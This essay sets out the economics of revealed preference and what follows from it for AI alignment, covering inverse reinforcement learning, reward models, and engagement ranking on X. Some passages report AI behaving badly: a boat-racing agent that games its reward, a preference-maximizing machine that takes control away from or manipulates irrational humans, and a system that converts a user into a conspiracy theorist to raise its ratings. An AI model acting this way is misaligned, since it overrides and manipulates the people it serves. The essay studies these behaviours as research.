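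The tourist's choices alone don't show whether waiting is better for her, because she steps in front of a taxi she hasn't seen and waits for one she has. Bernheim and Rangel therefore discard choices that a person makes while misreading her situation. That leaves only the choices in which she sees the taxi, and those favour waiting. But her step into the road doesn't prove that she misread it. A recording of her eye movements would be good evidence. This approach thus uses non-choice data, which Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to keep out of welfare judgements, though only to decide which choices count.

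Governments already disregard some people's choices, often without much evidence. Camerer notes that in most American states people can consent to sex at about 16 and vote at 18 but can't drink alcohol until 21. He finds it hard to believe that teenagers are ready for sex years before they are ready to drink.

It's harder to say which of the worker's two pension choices is mistaken. Some economists would try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this treats her as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The objection has little force against the tourist example, where she has an ordinary wish to stay alive and one false belief. It is serious for the worker because, without her inertia, her dislike of forms and her trust in whatever her employer recommends, she may have no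 settled preference about saving.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, identify a different problem with the criterion. They show that when people don't notice everything on the menu, the criterion can rank two options the opposite way from the person choosing. Suppose a bike buyer has one of the shopping habits they describe, looking up which shop has the largest selection and visiting only that one. North sells tourers and folding bikes, and South sells racers and tourers. If the shops are tied, she goes to North, which is nearer. She likes racers best, then tourers, then folding bikes.

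| Models in stock in town | She visits | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| racer, folding bike | North | folding bike |
| tourer, folding bike | North | tourer |
| racer, tourer | South | racer |
| racer, tourer, folding bike | North | tourer |

A shopper never buys a racer when a folding bike is in stock, and she once buys a folding bike when a racer is in stock. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the folding bike is better for her than the racer, even though it is the model she likes least.

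Masatlioglu and colleagues can recover her real ranking if they assume that what she notices doesn't change when something she hadn't noticed goes out of stock. The bike buyer fits this assumption because the shop she visits still has the largest selection if another shop runs out of something. She buys a tourer when all three models are in stock, but would buy a racer if there were no folding bike. She must therefore have noticed the folding bike and liked the tourer better. They need more data to learn that she likes racers better than tourers. Suppose that an even nearer shop sells only cargo bikes. With racers, tourers and cargo bikes in stock, she goes to South for a racer. If tourers sell out, every shop with any stock left has only one model, so she goes to the nearest of them and buys a cargo bike. By the same reasoning, she must have noticed the tourer and liked the racer better.

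Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel had already written that economists should take account of a person's mistakes about what her options are, when they know of them. But to know of them, economists need either non-choice data or an assumption about how she shops. With no assumption about attention, any choices would fit any preferences, because she might have overlooked everything she didn't buy.

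Kőszegi and Rabin go further and use choices to find the mistakes themselves. They start with bets for money, where it's obvious what a person wants. Suppose a coin has just come up heads three times, and a woman can choose between two bets on the next flip. The first pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, and the second pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. She takes the first, although with a fair coin it pays $102.50 on average and the second pays $105. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She apparently commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

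This lets us interpret choices where her tastes are less obvious. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the side she expects, so she must like oranges better, even though she is just as likely to end up with apples.

The gambler's fallacy explains what the woman does both after three heads and after three tails. An economist who refused to believe in mistakes could fit the same choices by saying that she simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads, but he would need another odd taste to explain what she does after three tails. Kőszegi and Rabin's method still has to assume that a dollar is worth as much to her when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails, which her choices can't establish.

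## Can an AI system learn what people value from what they do?

AI researchers adopted the idea of revealed preference from economics, though *The Case for Mindless Economics* doesn't discuss AI. Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, assumes that a machine can learn what people want by watching what they do or by asking them to compare options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) connect this assumption to the economists' tradition and say that AI researchers often take it for granted.

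### From behavior to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to maximize its total score. Good reward functions are hard to write. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program never finished the course because it could score more by driving in circles and crashing. In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer doesn't have to write the reward function. Instead, the machine observes someone doing the task and looks for a reward function that would explain her behavior.

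Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the first papers on the method, describes the problem as finding a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". "Optimal" means that the person makes no mistakes, so under this assumption a driver who misses her exit must have wanted to miss it.

Later researchers mostly assumed that people choose with some randomness. In the usual formula, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. (This β is unrelated to the one in the model of impatience.) Suppose candy is worth 2 to her and an apple 1. She picks at random if β is 0, takes the candy 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and takes it 95 percent of the time if β is 3.

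Under the formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is reasonable for slips. It works badly when a person keeps making the same mistake, because the system then infers a preference from the mistake. The American tourist in London looks left at every curb, and random error doesn't explain why she so seldom looks right.

Chatbot developers use ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, often with the same formula for noisy choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method assumes that, apart from noise, the choices come from a single scale on which the rater can place every answer.

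Gul and Pesendorfer would probably not call raters' judgments of AI answers revealed preference. A rater who marks one answer as better doesn't receive that answer instead of the other, so her rating is closer to a survey response than to a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as truthfulness, not which answer they would want for themselves.

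### What behavior can't settle

Both methods assume something about how people choose and use it to learn what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The machine observes only the actions that the two produce together.

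Suppose that a woman takes candy whenever she has a choice between candy and an apple. At least three descriptions fit her.

| | Reward for candy | Reward for an apple | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational candy lover | 1 | 0 | takes whatever has the highest reward |
| Perfectly irrational candy hater | −1 | 0 | takes whatever has the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | takes candy, whatever the rewards |

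A machine that stocks each woman's kitchen should buy candy for the first and apples for the second, and it doesn't matter what it buys for the third. The noisy formula has the same problem. Taking candy 73 percent of the time fits equally well with a β of 1 and candy one unit better than an apple, or a β of −1 and candy one unit worse.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three descriptions still fit. She is perfectly rational if the reward function gives one point to whatever she does and none to anything else, and perfectly irrational if it deducts a point instead. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, since her planner might ignore rewards altogether. The machine has no safe option either, because anything it does could fall short of the best outcome by at least half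 as much as the worst possible mistake would.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any correct description has to reproduce the woman's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The programs for the three descriptions in the table are barely longer than that, because each adds something like "one point for whatever she does" to the program for the behavior.

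A realistic description needs more detail. It might mention that she likes sugar, worries about her teeth and forgets about them when she is tired, and would have to specify how strong each tendency is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic description of those people would have to include the size of this bias, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity favors the silly descriptions over the realistic one.

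Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic descriptions are complex. Their result about the candy hater doesn't depend on that claim. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true description of a person and have the planner reverse the signs back, the new description predicts exactly the same behavior and is about as simple in any reasonable programming language. A machine therefore can't even tell from simplicity whether people want the things they pursue or the opposite.

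People can tell these cases apart, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One example might be that adults usually get what they want when the task is easy, which would rule out the candy hater.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more systematic assumption, called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. People should then make more mistakes when a problem is hard or they are in a hurry, and a decision someone has thought about longer is better evidence of what she wants. Choosing between candy and an apple takes little thought, so she is unlikely to get it wrong every time. Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation for her choices because habits save effort, but someone who saves effort sensibly would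 probably drop a habit of taking food she dislikes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this approach "may" solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to put into practice.

Evidence about what happens in a person's brain could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call his bet. She may want the money and think she will win because her hand is strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will win because he seems confident. An observer who could read the procedure Alice follows could see whether it uses her cards or Bob's behavior. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude this kind of non-choice data. Using it would still require an assumption about which process in Alice's brain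 counts as estimating her chances. Asking Alice also requires an assumption, because her answer is more behavior, and it is informative only if she is honest and understands her own motives.

### If welfare is choice

Most of this problem disappears on Gul and Pesendorfer's view. The candy lover, the candy hater and the creature of habit make the same choices, so they have the same choice utility, just as Ann has the same utility function whether she loves cake or hates it. All three count as better off with candy, and the machine has no hidden value to discover.

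A real system still has to predict what the woman will do. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their machine complete knowledge of this, but a real system has data on only some of her choices. Suppose the shop starts to sell dried mango. If she takes candy because she loves sugar, she may well try the mango, but if she always grabs what is next to the till, she will take it only if it is by the till. So the machine needs a theory of why she takes candy, even if the theory makes no difference to her welfare. Camerer's company faced the same difficulty with its new gadget.

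In familiar settings the machine can do without such a theory. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert it observed, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never identified that function. This is close in spirit to "as if" economics. But a machine that only matches people may repeat their mistakes, and people often want it to do better than they can. The choice definition partly allows for this. A weak chess player doesn't choose the winning moves, but she would choose winning over losing if offered the two results, and a machine could take winning as its goal.

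There is a serious argument for building machines that define a person's welfare by her choices. A machine that distinguishes between what she wants and what she does will sometimes calculate that she is choosing wrongly, which gives it a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that whenever a person is less than fully rational, a machine that maximizes her reward function can gain by changing her behavior, and the methods they list range from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. They conclude that a robot that served her preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human". A machine that uses this definition has no reason to take over, because if she would refuse to be overruled, she is by definition better off left alone. Gul and Pesendorfer make the same objection to economists acting as therapists, and it is more pressing for a machine that deals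 with millions of people.

The drawback is that the machine treats mistakes as preferences, so it would help the tourist step into the road. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would let it ignore such choices, but someone would have to identify them.

The definition also does little to stop a machine from changing what people choose. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, showing him the theories totals zero after two rounds and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

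The result depends on which of Bob's preferences the system serves.

| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | converts him, if it plans at least three rounds ahead |
| Bob's at the end | converts him, even if it plans only one round ahead |
| Bob's at the start | leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Those of every Bob he could become, who must all prefer its action to inaction | nothing |

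Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. Each one either makes the system too cautious to be much use or can reward influence that seems wrong. Even serving a person's original wishes can go badly. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

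These toy examples use invented numbers and show what a system would have an incentive to do, not what any existing system does. But they are awkward for Gul and Pesendorfer, who take people's wants as given. Bob would choose to avoid conspiracy theories before he sees one and would choose to see more of them afterward, so the definition gives two answers. Anyone who says the first answer is right because the system manipulated Bob is relying on something besides his choices. The numbers don't settle which answer is right either, because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, the same numbers in a different story can describe influence that looks desirable. For example, a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones could have Bob's ratings.

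### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies already rank posts by what users do. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel.

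Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the other set's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets lower than the other set's, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile toward political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets.

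Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said she wanted. The new top ten were less angry and hostile than the algorithm's. However, what people say they want has biases too. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

Gul and Pesendorfer could object that survey answers aren't choices, but they have a stronger objection. When a user replies to an infuriating tweet that is already on her screen, she isn't choosing it over another tweet, let alone choosing a feed full of such tweets. In their model of temptation, the evidence comes from choices between menus, and the equivalent here would be a choice between feeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating engagement as preference, but much weaker evidence against revealed preference.

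Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the same platform, now called X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values that users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm's selection from those posts was slightly negatively correlated with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

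People's likes and reposts also fitted their stated values, but their replies did not, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies were only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and then see more like them. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. Still, follows and reposts are behavior too, so a system that learned from them might serve people's stated values better without asking them anything.

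### Should machines aim at something other than preferences?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79 percent don't define values, 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 percent rely on maximizing utility in some form. They trace this use of preferences to revealed preference theory. Their percentages may exaggerate how common it is, because they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known papers, at least three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback.

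Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better data on preferences wouldn't be enough. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons, so a machine given only the ranking has little basis for placing a new option. Sometimes the reasons don't produce a ranking. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A reward function has to rate one option higher or both exactly the same, but she may not believe that either is better or that they are equally good.

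They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would help this person think about emigrating without pretending to know which option is best, and it might refuse to help her harm someone else. They accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They also argue that chatbot developers already do something like their proposal, since raters judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

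*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that preference data mislead in hard cases. If someone goes to Lisbon but thinks neither Lisbon nor Barcelona is better, her choice records a preference she doesn't have. But the paper argues that norms for a role don't solve the problem, because they can conflict in the same way. An assistant that should be both honest and kind will sometimes have no best answer. The paper also expects preference-based methods to stay important, partly because behavioral data are so abundant. This is a practical defense of the methods, but it doesn't show that preferences are the right target.

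In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize revealed preferences for mixing values with addiction, impulse and social pressure. Behavioral welfare economists try to filter these out, but Edelman and colleagues point out that every filter depends on a judgement from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this criticism and conclude that economists should stop filtering. Edelman and colleagues would rather make the judgements openly, using "thick models of value" that represent why people care about something as well as what they choose. They concede that these models are still mostly theoretical.

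Two papers move further from choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system can satisfy the preferences they express by shaping what they come to want. This generalizes Bob's case. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies toward dysfunction, and that AI should reflect people's aspirations, for example by being accurate when they would enjoy flattery. Gul and Pesendorfer would ask who decides which wishes are aspirations and which are flaws. *Position* answers that its standards describe the AI people would want on reflection. But that is a claim about what people would choose, as is the claim that the people affected would agree to a set of norms. A defender of choice could accept both proposals if people actually get to make the choice.
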